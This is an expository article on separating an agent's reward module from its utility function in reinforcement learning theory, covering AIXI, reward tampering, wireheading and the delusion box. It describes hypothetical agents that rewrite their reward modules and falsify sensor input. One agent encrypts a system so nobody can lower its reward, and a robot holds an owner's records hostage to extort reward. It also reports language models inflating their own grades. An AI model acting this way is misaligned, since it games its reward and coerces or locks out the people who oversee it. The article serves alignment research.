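# Reward modules and utility functions: modelling what an agent is paid separately from what it pursues

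## Background: agents, histories, rewards and expected utility

A utility function assigns a score to each possible course of events. In decision theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected score. A reward is a number that an agent receives while it acts, and it measures how well the agent is doing at that moment. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error, agents try to maximise the sum of their rewards, so that sum serves as their utility. This works for many purposes, but the mechanism that produces the reward (the reward module) is distinct from the function that governs the agent's choices. A designer can change either one without changing the other, and the agent's choices need not depend on the reward at all.

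The theory that separates an agent's rewards from what it pursues takes most of its notation from general reinforcement learning, a framework developed largely by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

### The cycle of action and percept

At each time step t, the agent picks an action a_t from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept e_t, also from a finite set. In reinforcement learning, the percept consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are moving its motors and sending data over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a "reward module" that checks whether the robot has reached a predefined goal. Leike's subject is learning, and he writes, "Where this reward signal originates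 does not concern us here."

The history h_t = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … a_t e_t is the full record of actions and percepts up to and including step t. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the latest percept contains everything relevant to what comes next (a Markov decision process). General reinforcement learning drops this assumption. Parts of the environment may be hidden from the agent, something it saw a thousand steps ago may matter now, and there may be traps it can't escape whatever it does later. The agent therefore has to base its decisions on the whole history.

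A policy π maps each history to an action. The true environment, μ, maps a history and an action to probabilities for the next percept. The agent does not know μ, but it has a belief ρ of the same form, where ρ(e | h a) is the probability it assigns to percept e after history h and action a. The agent computes its expectations with ρ, so it can calculate the value of a plan correctly and still be wrong about the world.

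In this setup, which Leike calls the dualistic model, the agent and environment interact only through actions and percepts. The model fits a program that plays chess or Go, but it often fails for a physical machine, which is part of the environment and may be able to modify itself.

### Utility, discounting and value

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define a utility function u that gives every finite history a number between 0 and 1. The number u(h_t) is the utility the agent gets at step t. To score an infinite future, they add up the utilities of its steps with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less:

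```
u(h_1) + γ·u(h_2) + γ²·u(h_3) + …
```

Their own sum starts one step earlier, with the utility of the empty history, which changes the total but not the ranking of plans. Discounting keeps the total between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Without it, the sum may be infinite, and an agent has no obvious way to choose between two plans with infinite totals.

An agent that gets utility 0.6 at every step, with discount factor γ = 0.9, has a future worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + … = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, out of a possible 10. Suppose it can switch to a plan that yields 0 for some number of steps and then 1 at every step forever. It will switch if the wait is four steps, because the plan is then worth 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.56, but not if the wait is five, because the value drops to about 5.90. The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent needs to plan. At γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the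 total weight, so an agent that ignores later steps can misjudge a plan by at most 1 per cent of the maximum.

The value function is the expected discounted sum that a policy would bring, by the agent's own belief. Everitt and colleagues define it recursively, with one formula for a history followed by an action (the Q-value) and one for a history alone (the V-value). With the expectation written out as a sum over percepts, they are:

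```
Q(h a) = Σ_e  ρ(e | h a) · [ u(h a e) + γ·V(h a e) ]
V(h)   = Q(h π(h))
```

The value of action a after history h is a sum over every percept e that could follow. Each term is the utility of the extended history h a e plus γ times the value of continuing from there under the policy π, all multiplied by the probability of e. The second line defines the value of a history as the value of the action π picks after it. In the example above, every step is alike, so the recursion reduces to V = 0.6 + 0.9·V, which again gives V = 6.

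An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value after every history. Such a policy does not always exist. Leike, drawing on a theorem of Tor Lattimore and Hutter, states that one exists if there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards are bounded, and the discount weights have a finite sum.

### Reinforcement learning as a special case

Nothing in the recursion mentions reward. To get reinforcement learning back, split the percept into observation and reward, and let the utility of a history be the last reward in it:

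```
e_t = (o_t, r_t)        u(h_t) = r_t
```

The value function then becomes the expected discounted sum of rewards. Under this special choice of u, utility depends only on the reward in the latest percept, and not on the agent's actions or anything else in the history. Two histories with the same rewards in the same order are therefore worth the same, and observations matter only because they help predict future rewards.

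Other choices of u use the history differently. In Everitt and colleagues' formulation, Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have utility 1 − ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability the agent's belief assigns to the history h. Less probable histories therefore have higher utility, and the function doesn't use reward. A utility function can also raise or lower a history's utility based on the agent's actions, which Everitt and colleagues regard as the main advantage over plain reward.

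In the 2012 forum post *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch points out that any reward scheme fits inside the utility framework, but a utility function must be specified before the agent starts. A supervisor with a reward button only needs to recognise a good outcome on seeing it, while someone who writes down u has to describe that outcome in advance, in terms of actions and percepts. Heinisch calls the second task a strictly harder problem.

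### AIXI

AIXI is an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, and much of the later theory consists of variations on it. Its belief is a weighted mixture ξ of roughly all computable environments. Each environment ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so one extra bit of complexity halves the weight. As percepts come in, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them well. AIXI chooses its actions using the recursion, with ρ = ξ and the last reward as utility. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

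*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, but adds that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. The measure is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior, the weights it gives to different environments. Leike proved that an unlucky or adversarial prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but says that under a bad prior it may never come to act optimally.

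AIXI is also outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. In AIXI's model of the world, nothing that happens can overwrite its policy. This is because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses, so none of them can contain it.

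### Putting a general utility function into AIXI

The formula for the value function changes only slightly when a utility u of the history replaces the reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis suggests that this change is unnecessary, since it holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some received number. But Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that results supporting the hypothesis typically rest on Markov assumptions, which do not hold for histories in general. They want a version of AIXI whose goal a user can specify, and as far as they know, theirs is the first rigorous treatment of a general class of utility functions for it.

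A utility function u can be unsuitable, for example, if it has no upper limit. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) showed, under assumptions he mostly finds plausible, that the expected utility of every policy is then undefined for an agent that gives every computable hypothesis some probability. Intuitively, a very short program can describe a very large payoff, so payoffs can grow faster than the probabilities of more complex hypotheses shrink.

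Even a utility function that stays between 0 and 1 can leave the agent without a best policy. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, gives an example with two actions, a and b. The agent gets utility 1 − 1/n if it first plays b at step n, and 0 if it never plays b. Waiting until step 10 yields 0.9 and waiting until step 100 yields 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, so an agent that keeps doing so never plays b and gets 0. To rule out such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous, which means that events very late in a history can change its utility only slightly. A discounted sum meets this requirement automatically. At γ = 0.9, two histories that agree for fifty steps differ in total utility by at most about 0.05, out of a maximum of 10.

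A harder problem is that some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs percepts, and some programs output a few and then nothing more. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, for the same reason that none can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. AIXI therefore has to keep them all, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure. This does little harm when the agent maximises rewards, because it just adds up those that arrive before the output stops. A general utility function scores entire histories, so whoever defines it must also decide what value to give a history that ends early.

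In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that, for a value-maximising agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives reward 0 forever. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent should do, but here it can change whether the agent should avoid death or seek it. An agent that receives 0.6 per step with γ = 0.9 has a future worth 6, which it loses by dying. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes that future worth −4, while death is still worth 0. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its true environment will try to avoid death when rewards range from 0 to 1, and will seek it when they range from −1 to 0.

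Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance. A hypothesis that stops making predictions gives no information about what comes next, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The agent then has a set of probability distributions (a credal set) instead of just one. They reduce this set to a single number with the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. The agent picks the policy that makes this lowest expected utility as high as possible.

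For ordinary reinforcement learning this gives the standard value function, provided that rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation after a silence is then reward 0 forever, which has the same value as stopping. If 0 is not a possible reward, the two readings differ, as one of the paper's examples shows. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has value 1 on either reading. Always taking action 2 has value 2/3 if silence is death. If silence is ignorance, the worst that can follow it is a reward of 1 per step, which adds another 2/3 and brings the value to 4/3, so the choice of reading can determine which policy looks better.

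The death reading lets a designer assign any utility to a history that ends, even one lower than the utility of every possible continuation. On the ignorance reading, a history that breaks off is always worth as much as its worst continuation. The ignorance reading is easier to compute with. If u is continuous and an algorithm can approximate it from below, then an algorithm can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. On the death reading this can fail, for instance when rewards may be negative.

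Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. They grant that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and that a principled way of rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 might work instead. In a forum summary of the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth notes that the conference version lacks complete proofs and that any application to safety would come much later. He does not expect a utility function that is both safe and useful to be easy to write down, and the paper does not try to provide one.

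## The reward module and the utility function as two separate objects

In the basic model of reinforcement learning, the agent receives the reward as part of its percept, and the model doesn't include the reward's source. In a real system, something has to produce the reward, such as a program running next to the agent, a circuit attached to a sensor, or a person with a button. That mechanism is part of the world, so the agent's actions can affect it. It therefore matters whether the agent is pursuing the mechanism's output or something else.

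Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, draw such a system as a diagram of connected parts. For each part, they ask whether it could be wrong and whether the agent could change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) replaces that report and covers much of the same material with a simpler kind of environment. Both works call the reward module a reward function.

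### What the reward module is

The reward module R_t is the mechanism that turns an input into the reward r_t at time t. It runs once per step, on what has actually happened, and it can change. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, write the change as R_t = f_R(R_{t−1}, s_t, a_t). Here s_t is the state of the world, meaning everything about it that the other variables leave out. The current module therefore depends on the previous module, the state and the action the agent has just taken. Everitt and Hutter have an equation of the same form. Without the random terms and some detail about sensors, their model of a single step is:

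```
s_t = f_s(s_{t−1}, a_t)           the world moves to a new state
R_t = f_R(R_{t−1}, s_t, a_t)      the module stays the same or changes
o_t = f_o(s_t, a_t)               the sensors produce an observation
r_t = f_r(R_t(h_t), s_t, a_t)     the module's output reaches the agent
```

Normally f_R returns the old module and f_r passes on the module's output unaltered. The equations also allow f_R to return a different module and f_r to alter the output. Because a_t appears in both functions, an action can alter the module that scores that same step.

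The module's input is the record of actions and observations in h_t. Many models make the reward a function of the state itself, but Everitt and Hutter object that a real module receives only observations of the state, and these observations can be false.

Everitt and colleagues give a small example of a module that changes. An agent in a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward is

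```
r_t = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)
```

Each Θ is either +1 or −1. At the start, the module wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The agent can flip the numbers by stepping on certain tiles. If it visits a user, they are set to the values the user intends, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both numbers to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds. Here R_t is the formula with its current numbers, and f_R is the rule by which the tiles and the user change them. The user's correction and the agent's interference both go through f_R, so we can't tell a legitimate change from tampering by the equation alone.

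The reward module can be a program or a human. Everitt and Hutter also consider a human who hands out rewards directly, and a reward predictor, a program that keeps learning from human feedback what to reward. An agent could in principle read a program's source code, but it can only guess at the rule a human follows.

### What the utility function is

The utility function u_t is the function by which the agent, at time t, scores histories when it compares plans. Everitt and Hutter define it on complete, infinite histories, so a discounted sum of per-step utilities is just one possibility. They write the value of a policy π as the expected utility, by the agent's belief, if its actions follow π:

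```
V(π) = E_ρ[ u | do(π) ]
```

Their diagram of the agent's parts looks roughly like this, with an arrow from each part to the part that depends on it:

```
RP → R → u
           ↘
             V → π → a
           ↗
         ρ
```

The agent takes the action a given by its policy π. The policy maximises the value V, which depends on the utility function u and the belief ρ. A designer can make u depend on a reward module R in different ways, or not at all. In some designs where u depends on R, R also depends on a reward predictor RP.

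The reward module responds to what has actually happened, and its output is a physical event, such as a voltage or a number in memory. During planning, the agent applies its utility function to possible futures and uses the output only to rank them. An agent can therefore assign a utility to a future in which its reward module no longer exists, and a module can keep delivering rewards to an agent whose choices don't depend on them.

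### Four ways to join them

The simplest choice is to set the utility of a future step equal to the reward the agent will receive then, so that u_t(h_k) = r_k for every later step k. This gives the reward-maximising agent. When it considers a plan, it predicts what the module will return at each step, allowing for any changes the plan makes to the module.

An agent can instead apply its current module to the future, so that u_t(h_k) = R_t(h_k). It imagines the history up to step k and asks what the module it has now would return. Everitt and Hutter call this simulation optimisation. In their phrasing, this agent evaluates simulations, whereas the reward-maximising agent simulates evaluations. They suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use the idea, in a 2007 design for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt and colleagues renamed it current-RF optimisation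 (RF for reward function) and describe it as a change of utility function. In their notation, with S_k for the state at step k, the two sums differ in a single subscript:

```
reward-maximising agent:      Σ_k R(S_k; Θ_k)
agent with current module:    Σ_k R(S_k; Θ_t)
```

This design probably needs an agent with an explicit model of its environment. Many practical systems have no such model and learn directly how much reward to expect from each action. Everitt and Hutter saw no way to separate simulation from evaluation in those systems, and left open whether it could be done.

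A designer can also write a utility function that doesn't involve the module, as in Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents. The system may still contain a module, perhaps as a gauge for its operators, but its readings matter to the agent only if they help predict something that u depends on. This approach requires somebody to describe the goal in advance.

The last option is to treat rewards as evidence. A value learning agent has a list of candidate utility functions U, gives each a probability, and scores a history by the weighted average:

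```
u_t(h_k) = Σ_U  ρ(U | evidence) · U(h_k)
```

Everitt and Hutter use a formula of this form, in which the evidence can be any data from a human, such as demonstrations or stated preferences. A reward is the simplest case. The designer still has to choose whether the agent uses only the evidence it has so far or the evidence it expects to have by step k. This resembles the earlier choice between the current and future modules, and it raises similar problems if the agent can influence the evidence.

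### An agent that can work or rewrite its module

Suppose that at each step an agent can work or idle. Working completes a task with probability 0.6, and idling never completes one. The original module returns 1 for a step with a completed task and 0 for any other step. The discount factor is 0.9. With either action, the agent may also install a new module that returns 1 for every step, starting with that one.

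If utility is the module's output, honest work is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, and rewriting is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent rewrites immediately, because working honestly for one step first would give only 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. Even if the original module penalised the rewrite by returning 0 for that step, rewriting would still be worth 9, so the agent would go ahead. If a failed attempt meant no reward ever again, the agent would still try whenever the chance of success was above 60 per cent.

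If utility applies the original module, honest work is still worth 6, but rewriting the module is now worth less than that. Suppose the agent works and rewrites on the same step. The original module gives that step an expected 0.6. From the next step on, the agent will judge its options by the new module, which returns 1 whatever the agent does, so working and idling are equally good. The example assumes that the agent idles. The original module returns 0 for every idle step, so the whole plan is worth 0.6.

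The value 0.6 depends on what the agent expects to do after the change. If it would go on working despite the tie, rewriting would also be worth 6. An agent that wrongly assumes it will stick to its present plan whatever happens to its module would give rewriting the same value. This assumption distinguishes the ignorant agents of Everitt, Filan and colleagues from their realistic agents.

Now suppose the utility function depends only on the number of completed tasks, not on the module. Rewriting the module then doesn't change what the agent will want later, so the agent keeps working under either plan. Both plans are worth 6, so it has no reason to rewrite the module or to protect it.

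For a value learning agent, the example needs some uncertainty. Suppose there are two kinds of task, only one of them counts, and the agent considers either equally likely. It can see when it completes a task, and the original module returns 1 only for the kind that counts. The agent works on one kind until its first completed task, when the reward shows which kind is right. This plan has a value V that satisfies

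```
V = 0.3 + 0.9 · (0.6 · 6 + 0.4 · V),   so   V ≈ 5.53
```

If the agent rewrites the module at the start, every reward is 1, so it never learns which kind of task counts. It can then expect only 0.3 per step, for a total of 3. This assumes that the agent knows its rewards now come from a module it rewrote. If it believed they still came from the original module, it might conclude that whatever it was doing was right.

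| What scores the future | Honest work | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| The module's future output | 6 | 10 |
| The original module | 6 | 0.6 |
| A fixed utility function that ignores the module | 6 | 6 |
| A utility function inferred from rewards (two kinds of task) | 5.53 | 3 |

Everitt and Hutter prove general results for the agents in the first two rows. For a reward-maximising agent whose highest possible reward is 1, any history with a reward of 1 at every step is optimal, regardless of what interference produced those rewards or how the original module would have scored the history. For an agent that applies its current module, such a history is optimal only if the current module also returns 1 throughout, which excludes any interference that the module scores below 1. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. They show which futures each utility function ranks highest,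 but not whether a given agent can reach them.

### Tampering with the signal, the module or its input

The reward the agent receives can differ in several ways from what the original module would have returned for what actually happened. Everitt and Hutter give examples of each, most of them hypothetical.

The signal is the number the module sends to the agent. In one scenario, an automated system administrator is watching the memory of a suspicious process and notices a variable that exactly matches its own reward. It sets the variable far above the normal range, then encrypts the whole system with a secret key so that nobody can lower the value again. This leaves the module unchanged. Interfering with the signal affects only the reward at the current step, so the agent has to keep interfering or keep control of the channel.

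Changing the module can have a lasting effect. An agent that receives software updates from its manufacturer might write its own update with a reward function that always returns the maximum. When the module is a person, the agent can change it without touching any code. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control that works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. This changes the rule by which the owner hands out rewards, even though the channel is still secure and the signal genuine.

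An agent can also give the reward module false or selective input without altering the module or the signal. A surveillance agent that gets more reward when there is less crime could short-circuit its cameras. A cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing dirt could point its sensors at the clean part of the room without damaging anything. In the extreme case, the agent builds a "delusion box" that gives it full control over its own observations.

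The reward-maximising agent may have a reason to do any of these things. The agent that applies its current module may have a reason to manipulate only the input. Its utility for a future step is R_t(h_k), which does not include future modules or future signals. A future action cannot alter R_t, because R_t is the module at the moment of choice. But h_k includes the agent's future observations, and the current module will score a convincing false observation exactly like a true one.

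Majha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about inputs from their own diagrams. If the reward depends directly on the state, the agent gains nothing by falsifying its observations. It has an incentive to do so only when the module takes observations as its input. They also simulated an approximate version of AIXI in grids 7 to 20 cells wide. Each grid contained a special tile that, depending on the experiment, replaced the reward signal, the reward function, the observations or the function that produces them. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while those with less computing power sometimes missed it. In one experiment the tile raised the reward to about 10^16, so a reward maximiser would be expected to choose it. The simulations confirm the calculation in a working program, but they are weak evidence about how easily a learning system would discover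 such an opportunity without a tile built for the purpose.

In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues group the cases differently. They count both interference with the module's code or output and improper influence on the feedback that trains the module as reward function tampering. They put false or selective input in a separate category.

### Is the distinction empty?

A critic could object that the distinction between the reward module and the utility function is only a matter of labels, because reward can express any per-step utility. For any utility function u that assigns a number to each step of a history, one can build a module that takes the whole history as input and returns u(h_k) at step k. An agent that maximises the module's output then maximises u.

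The objection is correct as long as nothing can interfere with the module or the signal. Then r_k = R_k(h_k) = R_t(h_k) at every future step, so the reward-maximising agent and the agent that applies its current module assign the same utility to every history and have the same optimal policies. The model behind AIXI places the agent outside its environment and has no term for a change to the module, so the distinction is unnecessary there.

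The two designs differ in which object scores the futures where the module has changed. In the work example, the original module and the reward agree on every history without a rewrite. On a history that begins with a rewrite, the rewards add up to 10 and the original module's expected scores add up to 0.6. Giving the module more information doesn't help, because even a module that detected tampering perfectly would no longer determine the rewards after the agent had replaced it. If the critic defines "reward" as what the original module would have returned, no mechanism in the world produces that number once the module has changed, and an agent that maximises it is scoring the future with its original module and calling the score "reward".

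A subtler version of the objection is that nothing objective determines where the module ends. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, one can treat the numbers Θ as part of the module, so that the current module is the formula with today's numbers. One can also treat Θ as an input to a larger module that never changes. Applying that larger module to the future means using the future values of Θ, which gives the reward-maximising agent again. Everitt and colleagues accept the underlying point, noting that their definition of tampering depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function and on conditions the user has in mind, so a standard model of the environment can't settle whether tampering has occurred. Rohin Shah, summarising the 2018 report in the Alignment Newsletter, worries about guarantees that depend on such modelling choices. He asks whether, if he wakes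 up refreshed and better at intellectual work, something has corrupted his policy or the same policy has received a new input about how rested he is.

This makes the distinction depend on which function the designer chooses for the agent to hold fixed when it looks ahead. The choice still affects behaviour, since in the work example one option leads the agent to rewrite its module and the other leads it to work. But a proof that an agent won't tamper with "its reward function" covers only the part of the system that the name refers to in the proof.

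### What the reward hypothesis settles

Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received number, may seem to support the critic. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions on finite histories, and start from the four standard axioms of expected utility theory:

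- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in a circle.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true after mixing both with the same chance of some third option C, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

By the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, an ordering that satisfies these axioms has a utility function whose expected value reproduces it. Turning that function into a reward is then easy. The reward for a transition (an observation and the action that follows it) is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far:

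```
r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)
```

In this formula, t is the transition and h·t is the history h with t added at the end. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. Suppose a robot should deliver one coffee and no more, so that a history has utility 1 if it contains exactly one delivery and 0 otherwise. The reward is then +1 for the first delivery, −1 for the second and 0 for every later one.

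This is the strongest support for the claim that a module with access to the whole history can express any goal of this kind. It has a practical cost. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the history, so a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, and for that they need a fifth axiom. It says roughly that putting a transition t in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which does not depend on the futures. With this axiom, and only with it, the utility breaks down step by step:

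```
u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)
```

The coffee goal fails this test. A single delivery with nothing after it has utility 1, so the reward r for a delivery must be 1. Two deliveries have utility 0. By the formula, three deliveries would then have utility 1 + γ·0 = 1, but they should have 0. No Markov reward on these transitions can express the goal, whatever the discount. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves a related result for three ways of specifying a task, and gives efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists.

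Other goals violate at least one of the first four axioms, so they also lack a utility function of this kind. One example is to maximise one reward while keeping the expected value of another above a limit. An option that breaks the limit on its own may satisfy it when mixed with a safer one, which can reverse a preference that independence requires to stay the same. Completeness also excludes goals whose parts cannot be compared, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable values.

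These results are about whether a reward function can express a goal. Bowling and colleagues treat the reward function as fixed, and their theorem has no counterpart to f_R, the rule by which a module changes. The reward hypothesis can therefore be true of a goal even if a reward-maximising agent would not pursue it. In the work example, a Markov reward of 1 per completed task expresses the goal perfectly, but the reward-maximising agent still rewrites the module.

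### What the agent pursues and what the designer wants

The designer's utility function u* differs from both R_t and u_t. Everitt and Hutter define it on the sequence of world states, because a designer usually wants certain things to happen rather than certain observations to appear.

Even before any tampering, the original module is unlikely to match u*. Everitt and Hutter note that designers don't fully know what they want, and can't put everything they do know into a program. The program also has access only to actions and observations, and may lack a good model for inferring the state from them. In the video game CoastRunners, for example, the designers wanted an agent to win a boat race, but the agent scored more by going in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats. The module, its input and the signal all worked as built. Applying the original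 module to the future would not have helped, because that module rewarded the circling.

Bowling and colleagues similarly separate an agent's own goals from those of a designer. The designer has its own stream of observations, which may contain more than the agent's, and sends the agent rewards that reflect preferences over that stream. The same conditions for expressing a goal as a reward apply, but to what the designer observes.

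To compare u* with the agent's utility function, Everitt and Hutter first have to put both on the same footing, since one scores states and the other scores histories. They define u*(h) as the expected value of u* given that the agent has experienced the history h. Misalignment is then the expected size of the gap between the two functions, over the histories that the agent's actual policy produces in the true environment μ:

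```
misalignment = E_μ[ |u(h) − u*(h)| ]
```

Here u(h) and u*(h) are utilities of the whole history. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents, so Everitt and Hutter rescale both functions to have mean 0 and mean square 1. They then show that

```
E_μ[u*]  ≥  E_μ[u] − misalignment
```

The left side measures how well things go by the designer's standards. The first term on the right measures how well the agent does by its own standards in the true environment. An agent that pursues its own utility function well and has low misalignment is therefore guaranteed to do well for its designer.

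The inequality also holds without the rescaling, so the work example can keep its original numbers. Suppose the designer wants completed tasks, with the same discount. A reward-maximising agent that works once, rewrites its module on that step and then idles has a utility of 10. The designer's expected utility is 0.6 and the misalignment is 9.4, so the bound of 10 − 9.4 = 0.6 is exact. If the agent could not rewrite the module, it would work honestly, its utility would equal the designer's on every history it produced, and its misalignment would be 0. The measure thus applies to an agent in a particular environment, and the same utility function can go from perfectly aligned to badly misaligned when the agent gains a new ability.

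The bound can also be far too pessimistic. An agent whose utility function conflicts with the designer's can still be useful if it is not capable enough to reach the futures where the two conflict. Everitt and Hutter thought in 2018 that this was true of most existing AI systems, and expected it to stop being true as systems came closer to fully optimising their own utility functions.

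## Agents whose utility is the reward they receive

In the earlier example, the reward-maximising agent did better by rewriting its module than by working. The general argument that a capable agent of this kind will interfere with its rewards has four premises:

1. The agent predicts the rewards its plans would bring.
2. Some of its actions change how the module produces or delivers rewards.
3. The agent predicts more reward from a plan that uses such actions than from any honest plan.
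4. It carries out the plan with the highest predicted reward.

If all four hold, the agent interferes. The last is true by definition for a reward-maximising agent. The other three concern what the agent knows and can do, and most of the disagreement is about them.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give conditions under which the conclusion is a theorem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on an observation. One action, a_w, always brings a reward of 1 and is available in every state. No honest action brings more than r_task on average, and r_task is below 1. The proof compares taking a_w forever with taking one honest action and then having the best possible future:

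```
Q(a_w) − Q(honest)  ≥  1/(1−γ) − [ r_task + γ/(1−γ) ]  =  1 − r_task  >  0
```

The discount factor γ drops out because the theorem assumes that interference works instantly, never fails and carries no penalty, so even a very short-sighted agent prefers a_w. If interference takes k steps of preparation without reward, its value is γ^k/(1−γ), and the agent's choice can depend on γ. For example, if honest work brings a reward of 0.6 per step, the agent will accept up to four steps of preparation when γ is 0.9 and up to fifty when γ is 0.99.

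Africa and Ting also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's reward for one-sentence news summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an external measure of quality served as the reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. On summaries, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so a good part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Giving a grade was part of the task, so the models did not have to discover a way to interfere with their reward.

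Trained agents can also wirehead when interference earns less reward than the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents on two tasks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave them a signal for relieving their own needs. The total they could collect from this signal had a provable cap. In both tasks, the agents relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving the task, although solving it was optimal at every setting the experimenters checked. The four premises are therefore sufficient but not necessary for interference, and whether trained systems maximise reward at all is a separate question.

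### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study what idealised agents modelled on AIXI do when they can control their own inputs. They place a device called a delusion box between the agent and an inner environment. Each action has two parts, a program d_t for the box and an ordinary action a'_t for the inner environment. The inner environment puts out an observation o'_t, and the agent receives whatever the program makes of it:

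```
a_t = (d_t, a'_t)        o_t = d_t(o'_t)
```

At first, the program copies its input. The box stands for any control a real agent might gain over its inputs, including reprogramming the hardware that gives it rewards.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps:

- The reward-seeking agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation. It weights all steps equally up to a fixed horizon, meaning a fixed number of steps ahead.
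- The goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 at the step when its observations satisfy a goal, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the weight, so it prefers to finish early.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent is the one described earlier, which prefers improbable histories. Only its utility at a fixed distance in the future counts. It does well by ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can.

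The reward-seeking agent programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate how high the agent's probability P that the box exists must be for it to use the box. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P per step, while not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), assuming that honest behaviour earns the full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 71 per cent for r̄ = 0.6. If honest behaviour earns only 0.6 in the other worlds too, 60 per cent is enough.

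The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal, but it also uses the box, because its utility depends only on its observations. It programs the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. If the fake sequence takes three steps and real success takes ten, the agent switches to the box once it assigns the box a probability above 2^(3−10), which is less than 1 per cent.

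The prediction-seeking agent makes many wrong predictions in a complicated world. It makes fewer mistakes learning that a box exists than learning how the whole inner environment works. Once it believes the box exists, it makes the box output something easy to predict.

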